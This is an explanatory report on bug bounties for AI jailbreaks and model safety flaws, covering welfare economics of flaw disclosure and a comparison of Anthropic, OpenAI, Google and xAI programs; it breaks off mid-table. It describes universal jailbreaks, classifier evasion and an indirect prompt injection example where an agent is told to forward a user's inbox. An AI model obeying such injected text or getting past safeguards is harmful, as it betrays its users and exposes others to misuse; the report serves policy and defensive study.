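# Do paid programs for AI jailbreaks and model safety flaws improve welfare?

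## What a jailbreak is, and why paying for software flaws is thought to help

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should have blocked. The companies that build the most capable models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon, but outsiders keep finding ways around the refusals. Since 2024, some developers have paid these outsiders to report what they find. The idea comes from software security, where many large firms run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published conditions.

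A bounty can benefit the company that pays it without benefiting society. The standard argument for software bounties is that they benefit both, because the money attracts friendly researchers, and it is better for them to find a flaw and the firm to fix it than for a criminal to find and use it. Security researchers have argued about this since at least 2004, with data on both sides.

The software answer may not carry over to AI. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and a patch (a corrected version of those lines) removes it. A jailbreak exploits behavior that a model learned in training, so there is no faulty line to correct. A developer who blocks one version of the trick may leave a similar one open, or may start blocking harmless requests as well. Fixes can reach users faster with AI, though. Many people use the leading models over the internet, on machines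 that the developer controls, so the developer can change the defenses there all at once. A software firm may wait months for its customers to install a patch.

### Jailbreaks and the layers around a model

A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question or setting and unblocks only that. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the published rules of one paid program, makes this distinction and offers its rewards for universal jailbreaks. Someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen has many questions to ask, many of which depend on earlier answers, and would need a new narrow jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak would let them use the model more or less as an unrestricted assistant.

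A jailbreak is one kind of model safety flaw, which is any reproducible way to make an AI system cause harm, other than a conventional software vulnerability. Indirect prompt injection is another kind, in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, hoping to hijack the agent. For example, an agent that sorts a person's email might open a message that tells it to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A misconfigured server at an AI company is a conventional software vulnerability, and Anthropic takes reports of that kind through a different channel.

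A safeguard is any layer that prevents misuse of a model. A hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and receives users' text over the internet, can have several. The developer can close a user's account or limit some capabilities to customers it has vetted. A safety classifier, which is a separate AI system, may check requests and block those it judges harmful. If a harmful request gets through, the model itself may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model answers, a classifier can check the answer too and cut it off. Staff or software monitoring the account's traffic may later notice a pattern that wasn't visible in any single exchange.

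A jailbreak that works on the model alone can fail against the whole system, and one that beats the whole system is more valuable. Anthropic asks participants for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, and lists testing its monitoring as one of the program's aims.

Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, such as a biology student's question about how a virus enters a cell. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also produces more of these false refusals. Software patches have no close equivalent to this tradeoff, since a good patch causes users little trouble beyond installing it.

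All of this assumes the developer keeps control of the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, and the developer can't fix that copy later.

### From report to payment

Google runs one of the largest software bounties, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Google publishes rules and a table of maximum rewards, which depend on the type of flaw and how much damage it could do. Researchers look for flaws without a contract or promise of pay, and report what they find. Google's engineers then triage each report, judging its quality and the severity and impact of the flaw, and pass any real problem to the team responsible for the product. Most reports lead to no bugs, though one report can lead to several. Some bugs turn out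 to be duplicates because they share an underlying cause. Reviewers at Google decide the final reward, with bonuses and penalties for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In 2023 Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries.

Triage takes skilled staff time even when a report leads nowhere, so measuring a program's effect on welfare means counting the time spent on useless reports as well as useful ones. Duplicate reports are a nuisance to sort, but if two people found the same flaw independently, that is evidence that an attacker might have found it too.

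A jailbreak bounty works the same way but requires a different kind of proof. Someone who finds a software flaw can often show that a program crashes or leaks data it should protect, while someone who finds a jailbreak has to show how much harmful information the model gives and how good that information is. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of questions about biological threats and pays them on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. It also requires participants to maintain secrecy, even about jailbreaks it has already addressed.

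### What a purchased report is worth

One line of arithmetic can hold the main arguments about software bounties. For a single report,

net gain = r·s·H − q·H − F − C

where:

- r is the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway;
- s is the share of that harm which the fix removes;
- H is the harm the flaw would do in attackers' hands;
- q is the added chance of misuse because someone reported the flaw;
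- F is what the fix costs users;
- C is the effort that goes into searching for flaws and handling reports.

When a developer buys a report of a flaw, the net welfare gain is the harm the purchase prevents minus the harm and costs it causes, compared with what would happen if nobody reported the flaw.

The chance r depends mainly on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, fixing it prevents no harm, however alarming it looks in the report.

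Even a perfect fix does not guarantee a high s, because attackers may switch to another flaw in the same product. With AI models, they might use the same jailbreak on a competitor's model if it works there too, which researchers call transfer. In either case, much of the harm still happens despite the fix.

For a jailbreak, H includes only the capability gain, which is what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If the model only repeats what a search engine would find, H is close to zero.

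Reporting a flaw creates a risk of leakage, which means that the reported attack reaches people who would misuse it. q measures this risk. The finder writes the attack down, and the report is then stored in inboxes and databases and seen by staff and contractors. In software, the patch itself can also reveal the flaw, since attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the firm repaired.

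The formula leaves out the bounty because it is a transfer payment, which economists don't count as a social cost. If a developer pays $20,000 for a report, the developer is $20,000 poorer and the finder is $20,000 richer, but the payment itself uses up no resources. Society does use up the finder's time and computing power, the time of everyone who searched and found nothing, and the hours staff spend on triage. C already includes all of these. Adding the bounty would count much of them twice, because people will put in roughly as much work as they expect to earn back.

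The size of the bounty still matters indirectly, because a larger one leads people to search more. The extra searching raises C and may or may not produce reports that would not otherwise have been submitted. If a hundred people compete for one prize, their combined effort can use up most of its value, or more than all of it if they overestimate their chances. A report also counts as a benefit of the payment only if nobody would have submitted it for free.

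Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers had a one in ten chance of finding and using the flaw (r = 0.1), and that the harm would have been $10 million. The fix removes 90% of the harm (s = 0.9), and reporting adds half a percentage point to the chance of misuse (q = 0.005). The fix costs users $50,000, and searching and handling cost $100,000. The expected harm prevented is 0.1 × 0.9 × $10 million = $900,000, and the expected harm from leakage is 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000. The net gain is $900,000 − $50,000 − $50,000 − $100,000 = $700,000.

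That is a comfortable margin, but some terms could reverse it more easily than others. The table changes one term at a time and holds the rest fixed.

| Term | Value in the example | The report does net harm if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| r, attackers would have found and used it | 0.1 | below about 0.022 |
| s, share of harm removed | 0.9 | below 0.2 |
| H, harm | $10 million | below about $1.8 million |
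| q, added chance of misuse | 0.005 | above 0.075 |
| F, cost of the fix to users | $50,000 | above $750,000 |
| C, searching and handling | $100,000 | above $800,000 |

The probabilities are the worrying part because nobody observes them directly. A firm can estimate its triage costs from payroll records, but it is much harder to tell whether attackers had a 10% or a 2% chance of finding a given flaw. In this example, that difference determines whether the net benefit is positive or negative.

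The harm H multiplies both the benefit and the leakage, so greater harm strengthens the case for buying a flaw only if r·s is greater than q. If r·s is smaller than q, a larger H makes the purchase worse. For a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe, F and C are small by comparison, and the value of the purchase depends almost entirely on whether it removes more risk than it adds.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

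Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, put the argument for finding flaws to an empirical test in a 2004 workshop paper. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw in some widely used program, and who can either tell the vendor or keep quiet. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor releases a patch, and with the patch comes public knowledge of the flaw. Users install patches slowly, so attacks follow. Rescorla writes C_pub for the cost of these attacks. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p_r that someone else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumes the worst, which is that this person is always an attacker. The attacker exploits the flaw privately for a while, at a cost C_priv, until the victims notice, and then the public phase runs just as it would have done before. If nobody else finds the flaw, no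 harm occurs at all. Telling the vendor therefore lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This is the condition that r·s must exceed q, with a pessimistic assumption about q. In Rescorla's model, disclosure always triggers public attacks. If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p_r must exceed 0.8 for telling the vendor to be worthwhile.

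To estimate p_r, Rescorla looked at how fast people find flaws. Suppose researchers and attackers find flaws at random. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its life, then any one flaw had about a 5% chance of being found, and the chance of a second discovery can be no higher. The total number of flaws is unknown, but the rate of reports over time gives evidence about it. When the stock is small, each fix reduces it noticeably and reports decline over the years. Depletion is this shrinking of the stock of usable flaws as people find and fix them. Regeneration is the refilling of the stock by new versions, features and techniques. If reports for a single version of a program do not decline, the stock is probably too large for fixes to reduce it noticeably, and p_r is close to zero.

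Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He followed four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and found no statistically reliable downward trend in the rate of discovery for any of them. He also dated the introduction of 1,391 vulnerabilities. Of the yearly groups introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. On the most favorable reading, flaws had a half-life of about 2.5 years (another passage of the paper gives 3.5), but the data did not rule out zero depletion. Severe flaws, if anything, ran out more slowly than ordinary ones.

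Rescorla concluded that even slow depletion of flaws did not justify disclosing them. If attackers will eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet postpones the harm, and people generally prefer a later harm to an earlier one. Economists express this preference with a discount rate. At 3% a year, Rescorla calculated, an attacker's discovery would have to cause at least 12% more damage than a researcher's for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 12% a year, it would have to cause 52% more. He doubted that the gap was so large, because attackers who use a flaw widely tend to reveal it.

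A reader writing on the blog Freedom to Tinker in 2004 was not surprised by the number of flaws. By the post's rule of thumb, commercial code has one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, so any large product has thousands. The reader was more surprised that the supply of flaws was not being depleted.

Rescorla's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledged. He had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so reports could have stayed steady because more people were searching, even as flaws became scarcer. His conclusion covers only the routine publication of further examples of known classes of flaw, not research into new classes. He also says in a footnote that finding flaws may well be worthwhile if a vendor can fix them without revealing them. That was rare in 2004, because vendors had to send patches to every customer. The operator of a hosted model doesn't have to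 send out a patch, which removes the main reason for Rescorla's pessimistic estimate of q, though flaws can still leak in ordinary ways.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Critics disputed the assumption that people search for flaws at random. In June 2004, one objected on a mailing list that he often found the same flaws as other people. Rescorla replied that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question that had not been studied enough.

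In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment of the University of Cambridge measured how often people independently find the same software flaw. He searched Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 for flaws with more than one credited finder, then checked, in the finders' published reports or by writing to them, that they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.69%) had two or three independent finders. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft did not always credit later finders and because a second finder had to report the flaw before the patch came out, usually within about three months. However, the figure only measures overlap among researchers who reported what they found, and attackers may look in other places.

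Ozment also suggested that finders discover the same flaws because they use similar tools and focus on the parts of a product that matter most for security. When someone publishes a new class of flaw, many people search for examples at once. If so, a single value of r for all flaws is misleading, because r may be high for a flaw that is easy to find with this year's popular tool and almost zero for an obscure one in the same program.

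Until 2017 there was little hard evidence on how often software flaws are rediscovered, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, even though intelligence agencies faced this question whenever they chose between reporting a flaw and keeping it for their own use. In *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris assembled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from several vendors and concluded that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work. They also issued an update to the study, which Harvard's Belfer Center lists under the title *Taking Stock*, so the direction of the finding is safer to rely on than an exact rate.

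A report from the research organization RAND in the same year points the other way. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody has found but the public does not yet know about. According to the security firm Flashpoint, they put the average time between private discovery and public disclosure at 6.9 years. At a constant rate, about one in seven of these flaws would become public each year. The two studies can both be right, because a flaw that stays secret for years is likely to be hard for others to find, while a list of reported bugs will include many easy ones.

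In the invented example above, these estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. With r at Ozment's 7.69%, the report is worth about $490,000. If only a quarter of the people who rediscover a flaw are attackers, r falls to 1.9% and the report does about $27,000 of net harm. Ozment's window was short, and over several years more attackers would have had a chance to rediscover the flaws. But a rediscovery rate below 10% is not enough to show whether reporting helps or harms overall, because much depends on whether the second finder is an attacker.

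### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

In 2006, Ozment returned to depletion with Stuart Schechter in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, because they reasoned that if depletion did not show up there, it would hardly show up anywhere. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years through the source code to the version in which each first appeared, and found that 87 were already in the study's starting version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Using a model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the starting version by the end of the period.

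This is good evidence that searching can reduce the number of flaws left in software, and it contradicts Rescorla's finding of no clear trend. The data were cleaner than Rescorla's, but neither study could measure search effort, so part of the decline might reflect waning interest in old code. The decline was also slow, since half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find.

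The remaining 53 flaws came from code that the developers added or changed during the study. One early release had the highest density, with 33 reported flaws per million new lines. It added encryption and key-exchange components meant to make the system more secure. The study suggests that such code may attract extra attention from people hunting for flaws, so the density may reflect their effort as much as the quality of the code. New code was still adding flaws to OpenBSD while old ones were being fixed. OpenBSD made progress partly because so little of it changed, with 61% of the lines in the last version identical to those in the first.

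### When a paid market does harm

The studies so far examine whether finding flaws is useful. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang (2005) examine what happens when someone pays for them. They built an economic model of firms such as iDefense, which bought reports from researchers and passed the information to paying clients, and compared this market with a public body of the CERT type, which receives reports from volunteers and warns everybody. In the model, the market almost always lowers welfare, even though payment should bring in more reports. This is because the firm gains from leaking what it has bought, since a subscription is worth more when people without one are in danger. Welfare improves if something prevents the firm from leaking. Kannan and Telang also find that the market does worse than the public body when researchers would have volunteered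 their reports.

The buyer in this model is a broker, which resells knowledge of flaws in other companies' products. A software firm that runs a bounty for its own product can fix the flaw, and a leak would hurt its own customers and reputation. So the result does not show that vendor bounties are harmful. It shows that q depends on the buyer's incentives as well as its security, and that a buyer may gain very little by paying for reports that volunteers would have sent in anyway.

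### When the software argument holds

For a bounty to help, attackers must have a real chance of finding the same flaw. The case for paying is strongest for flaws that common tools can find or that belong to a class that has recently become fashionable. It is weakest for an obscure flaw that took one gifted person months to find, even if that report is the most impressive the firm gets all year.

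A fix has to reach users before attackers exploit the flaw. Automatic updates and quiet repairs help with this. Where a patch reveals the flaw and users take months to install it, Rescorla's inequality applies almost fully, and a firm can do harm by buying a report and acting on it in good faith. A fix that breaks things for ordinary users also counts as a harm.

Paying for a report of a flaw helps only if a leak would harm the buyer. It would usually harm the product's vendor, but may not harm a broker. Searching for flaws and triaging reports must also cost less than the harm they prevent. That condition is easy to meet for a flaw in a payment system, but much harder to meet for the many minor reports that a generous bounty can attract.

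A bounty can pass all of these tests on a single report without making the product safer over time. The product gets safer only if its makers and the hunters remove flaws faster than new versions add them. OpenBSD managed this with code that stayed mostly the same for seven and a half years, and it still took more than two and a half years to clear half of the old flaws that people eventually reported. When makers replace a product every few months, there isn't that much time to remove its flaws.

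## What AI developers pay for and on what terms

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. It offered up to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded model safety issues, including jailbreaks, which researchers could report through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." In the formula, this means OpenAI expected s, the share of harm that a fix removes, to be low.

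Google extended its own bounty to generative AI products in October 2023, but it was cautious for a different reason, which concerned H, the harm the flaw would do. It refused to pay for harmful uses of its AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting a model to give a dangerous answer that anyone could find online (Google, 2023).

### The programs in order

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak that could defeat a safeguard system the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms, handled the program, and researchers had to apply for an invitation by August 16,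 2024. The focus on universal jailbreaks was new, but the announcement mentions an earlier invitation-only program that paid for safety issues in released models. Axios' report on the announcement, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), may therefore slightly overstate the case in saying that, as late as August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

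If a developer tests a safeguard before release, as software firms do with their products, it can change the system without disrupting users, and attackers have no live system on which to use a leaked jailbreak. These advantages disappear if the developer releases the system before acting on the reports.

Anthropic has also run a challenge open to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, with $10,000 for the first person to pass them all using different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to pass them all with a single jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, more than the two prizes combined.

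In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for another short program. Participants attacked an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These safety classifiers follow a written list of principles about what content to allow. The program closed on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program with no end date that covered its next model, Claude Opus 4.

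OpenAI began paying for jailbreaks that summer. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI wrote ten questions about biological and chemical dangers and offered $25,000 to the first person who could get all ten answered with a single jailbreaking prompt. The first team to get all ten answered with several prompts would receive $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for a new model in September, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation.

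By March 2026, Anthropic had narrowed its continuing program to biological threats and was offering up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get free access, for authorized testing only, to a test version with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's latest and most advanced system. This means they don't have to pay for the thousands of messages a search can take. Anthropic occasionally adds a targeted round on classifiers it hopes to release later.

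OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April and again offered $25,000. It covered the model only inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and the challenge had five questions instead of ten. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on July 27.

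Anthropic opened a second channel at about the same time, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) invites researchers to use HackerOne to submit any they find in Fable 5, a model released that June. It's not clear that Anthropic pays for them. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, calls the channel a bug bounty but gives no amounts. In its announcements, Anthropic says it reviews submissions but doesn't mention a reward.

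The table compares these offers with OpenAI's public program for other safety flaws. "Not stated" means the company's announcement has no term on the point.

| Program | Target | Test | Top reward | Access | Confidentiality | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguard system | One jailbreak, a set number of harmful questions | $15,000 | Invitation | Not stated | Applications until August 16, 2024 |
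| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics | $25,000 | Invitation | Not stated | Ended May 18, 2025 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000, first finder only | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Testing from July 29, 2025 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000, first finder only | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Testing from September 16, 2025 |
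| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Classifiers on its latest model | One jailbreak, a set of biological questions | $35,000 for each novel jailbreak | Accepted applicants, free test access | Non-disclosure agreement | Continuing |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agents and other products | For agent hijacking, success at least half the time | $7,500 (reported) | Public | Not stated | Continuing |
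| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt, five questions, no moderation triggered | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Testing until July 27, 2026 |
| Anthropic cyber channel, July 2026 | Fable 5 | Potential cyber jailbreaks | None announced | Through HackerOne | Not stated | No end date given |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Universal jailbreak of a fixed biology challenge | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | Continuing |

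### What a finder has to show

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer money for universal jailbreaks, but not for quite the same thing. OpenAI's top prize requires a single prompt that works from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation. A method that gets all ten answers, but only by spending an hour on each and adjusting the approach every time, would satisfy a patient attacker. Under the 2025 rules, it could earn $10,000 at most, or perhaps a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

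Developers still have a good reason to pay most for the single prompt, because anyone can copy and paste it, including people with no skill at jailbreaking, so it could do more harm if it spread. It is also easy to check. But a safeguard that nobody has beaten under these rules may be weak against long conversations.

In the 2025 rounds, OpenAI paid the full prize only to the first finder, whereas Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak. For five different universal jailbreaks, Anthropic could owe up to $175,000, while OpenAI would have owed $25,000 plus anything it chose to add. A first-finder prize makes sense if the developer mainly wants to learn whether anyone can break the safeguard. But if each fix removes a separate danger, the second jailbreak may be worth as much as the first, and its finder should have a reason to report it. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement offers $50,000 for "a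 universal jailbreak" and no longer says that only the first one counts.

These differences make it hard to treat the rising rewards as a trend. OpenAI offered $25,000 for ten answers in 2025 and the same amount for only five in April 2026, but harder questions or stronger safeguards could have made the second challenge more difficult. The announcement of the increase to $50,000 doesn't include a reason.

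Both companies keep a lot of discretion over payment. Anthropic decides by its own criteria whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn anything, and OpenAI decides whether a partial success deserves an award. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since assessing the quality of a biology answer takes expert judgment. As a result, the advertised figure is a maximum, and researchers can't easily estimate their likely payment in advance.

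### Paying for hijacked agents

OpenAI's public program for safety flaws excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 to cover harms that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, mainly indirect prompt injection. A report of prompt injection qualifies if, at least 50% of the time, an attacker's text can make someone else's agent do something harmful or leak that person's private information.

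The program also covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about how the models reason, and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case when they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. It will not pay for a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or give information that a search engine would find. Researchers who want to be paid for jailbreaks must apply to the private biology programs.

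SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top reward of $7,500 for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to address it. OpenAI told researchers that the goal was to reward "bug fixes" and that it could not pay for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI had widened the kinds of harm it would pay for, but, much as it had in 2023, it still ran its public program for flaws with a definite repair.

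The 50% rule helps with triage. A language model can respond differently to identical input, so one failed attempt to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that it doesn't work. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the reviewer would need about 345 tries for the same chance.

Attackers do not need such reliability. An attack that works only 5% of the time would hijack 500 agents if someone hid its instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents visit. OpenAI may still accept a report of such an attack, but its rule gives researchers little reason to look for attacks that are easy to repeat and usually fail. For these attacks, the threshold reduces C, the cost of searching and handling, but leaves some harm in place.

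### Developers that don't pay for jailbreaks

Google has explained its refusal most fully. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written in 2024, gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes the effect on other users hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to say when two jailbreaks are the same one.
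- There may be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, and it may be impossible to stop them all.

Google's first reason seems the weakest. If a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, the victims are not users of the product, so the effect on other users is the wrong thing to measure. Duplicates are a real problem, but they mostly add to the work of triage. The last reason is the most serious, because if the supply of jailbreaks really is endless, buying one may not reduce the number that attackers can find.

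Google said that jailbreaks had real, negative effects and that researchers kept asking it to include them in its program. It said it planned to give grants to selected researchers to study them. A grant pays for research whether or not it finds a particular flaw, so Google would not have to decide what a single jailbreak is worth.

A year later Google launched a dedicated AI bounty with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program still excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encouraged people to report them. According to SecurityWeek, Google thought a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's content.

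The private biology programs address some of Google's objections, although they don't limit the number of possible jailbreaks. A fixed set of questions lets reviewers measure how much a jailbreak unlocks, and limiting the number of participants keeps triage manageable. Because the programs focus on biological threats, a successful jailbreak has a potentially large H, and the developer doesn't pay for jailbreaks that produce only trivial harm.

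Other developers have mostly offered nothing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as running a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI announced its first one that month. The comparison found that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract a model's training data. It found no program at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

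In its security notices, xAI offers researchers between $250 and $20,000 for a security flaw in one of its products, depending on severity. For a jailbreak or a prompt injection, it gives the address of its safety team and mentions no reward.

### Secrecy

Anthropic's two bounties have very different disclosure terms. In its rules for ordinary security flaws, as of May 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only that they agree on the timing with the company. It also promises never to stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company. That program does not cover jailbreaks.

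Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak program sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal the jailbreaks they find, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

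OpenAI's terms are similarly broad. The agreement for its ChatGPT agent bounty covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications, and the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds used the same language. By contrast, Google sums up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence." For the AI flaws it does buy, it lets researchers publish once they have given it time to fix the problem.

Developers have a reason to restrict publication of jailbreaks more strictly than publication of ordinary software flaws. A security researcher who waits for a patch can usually publish without helping anyone attack an up-to-date product. If the fix for a jailbreak stops only one version of it, publication could help attackers find another. The test questions also need protection because they indicate which information the developer considers most dangerous.

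But the agreement also covers flaws that Anthropic has already addressed, and it doesn't repeat the promise about telling other companies. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model appears to need Anthropic's consent to warn that competitor. Secrecy lowers q, the added chance of misuse, but it could also leave the same flaw unfixed in other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check how well Anthropic fixed the flaw.

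### How the prices compare with security bounties

OpenAI offers more for the most serious security flaws than for a jailbreak. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. It raised the rewards again on November 2, 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

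The new maximum depends on bonuses, because the base reward for an exceptional critical flaw is still $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, then adds a bonus for researchers with a long record in the program. The first two bonuses bring the reward to $149,500, so the published total of $171,925 implies that the third multiplies it by another 1.15. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this total is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone.

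| What OpenAI would pay for | Top amount |
|---|---|
| Exceptional critical security flaw, with bonuses | $171,925 |
| Exceptional critical security flaw, base reward | $100,000 |
| One-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, with bonuses | $51,577 |
| Universal biology jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Other critical security flaw in a core product, base reward | $30,000 |
| Agent hijacking and other safety flaws | $7,500 (as reported in March 2026) |

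The top reward for a security report is about 3.4 times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The account takeover may be a fairer comparison, and it would earn almost exactly as much as the jailbreak. Before the increase, according to Clubic, OpenAI would have paid $6,500 for an account takeover, so for the four months between July and November it offered far more for the jailbreak than for an ordinary critical flaw.

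The prices don't show which flaw is more dangerous. A flaw that exposes private chats hurts OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI loses business when they leave. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers, and OpenAI would suffer only a small part of the harm. A company that set prices by its own losses would therefore pay less for jailbreaks than is best for society. It might also pay less because it expects a weaker fix, which would be a sensible reason, and the price alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

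The maximum can also be much higher than what researchers usually receive. Punto Informatico reports that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 under the old prices for a flaw that let them read private chats.

Companies have published only scattered totals for these programs. In the first year of its bounty for generative AI, Google received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in the rest of Google's program. Google therefore paid roughly $2,100 for each report that led to a change, not counting staff time on the others. By October 2025, Google's payments for flaws in its AI products had passed $430,000, SecurityWeek reported. That sum excludes jailbreaks, which Google doesn't pay for. OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity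 Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

The clearest public figure for jailbreak payments is the $55,000 from Anthropic's open challenge. The announcements of the private programs give prices but don't say how many universal jailbreaks, if any, the companies have bought, so outsiders cannot work out from them what a useful report costs.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

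Security teams can rate software flaws on a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. xAI asks researchers to include such a rating in their reports because its payments depend on severity. Jailbreaks had no equivalent scale, which became a problem in June 2026, when a jailbreak report led to the temporary suspension of Fable 5 and people disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which selected organizations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for defensive cybersecurity.

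Anthropic published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and a reviewer scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences |
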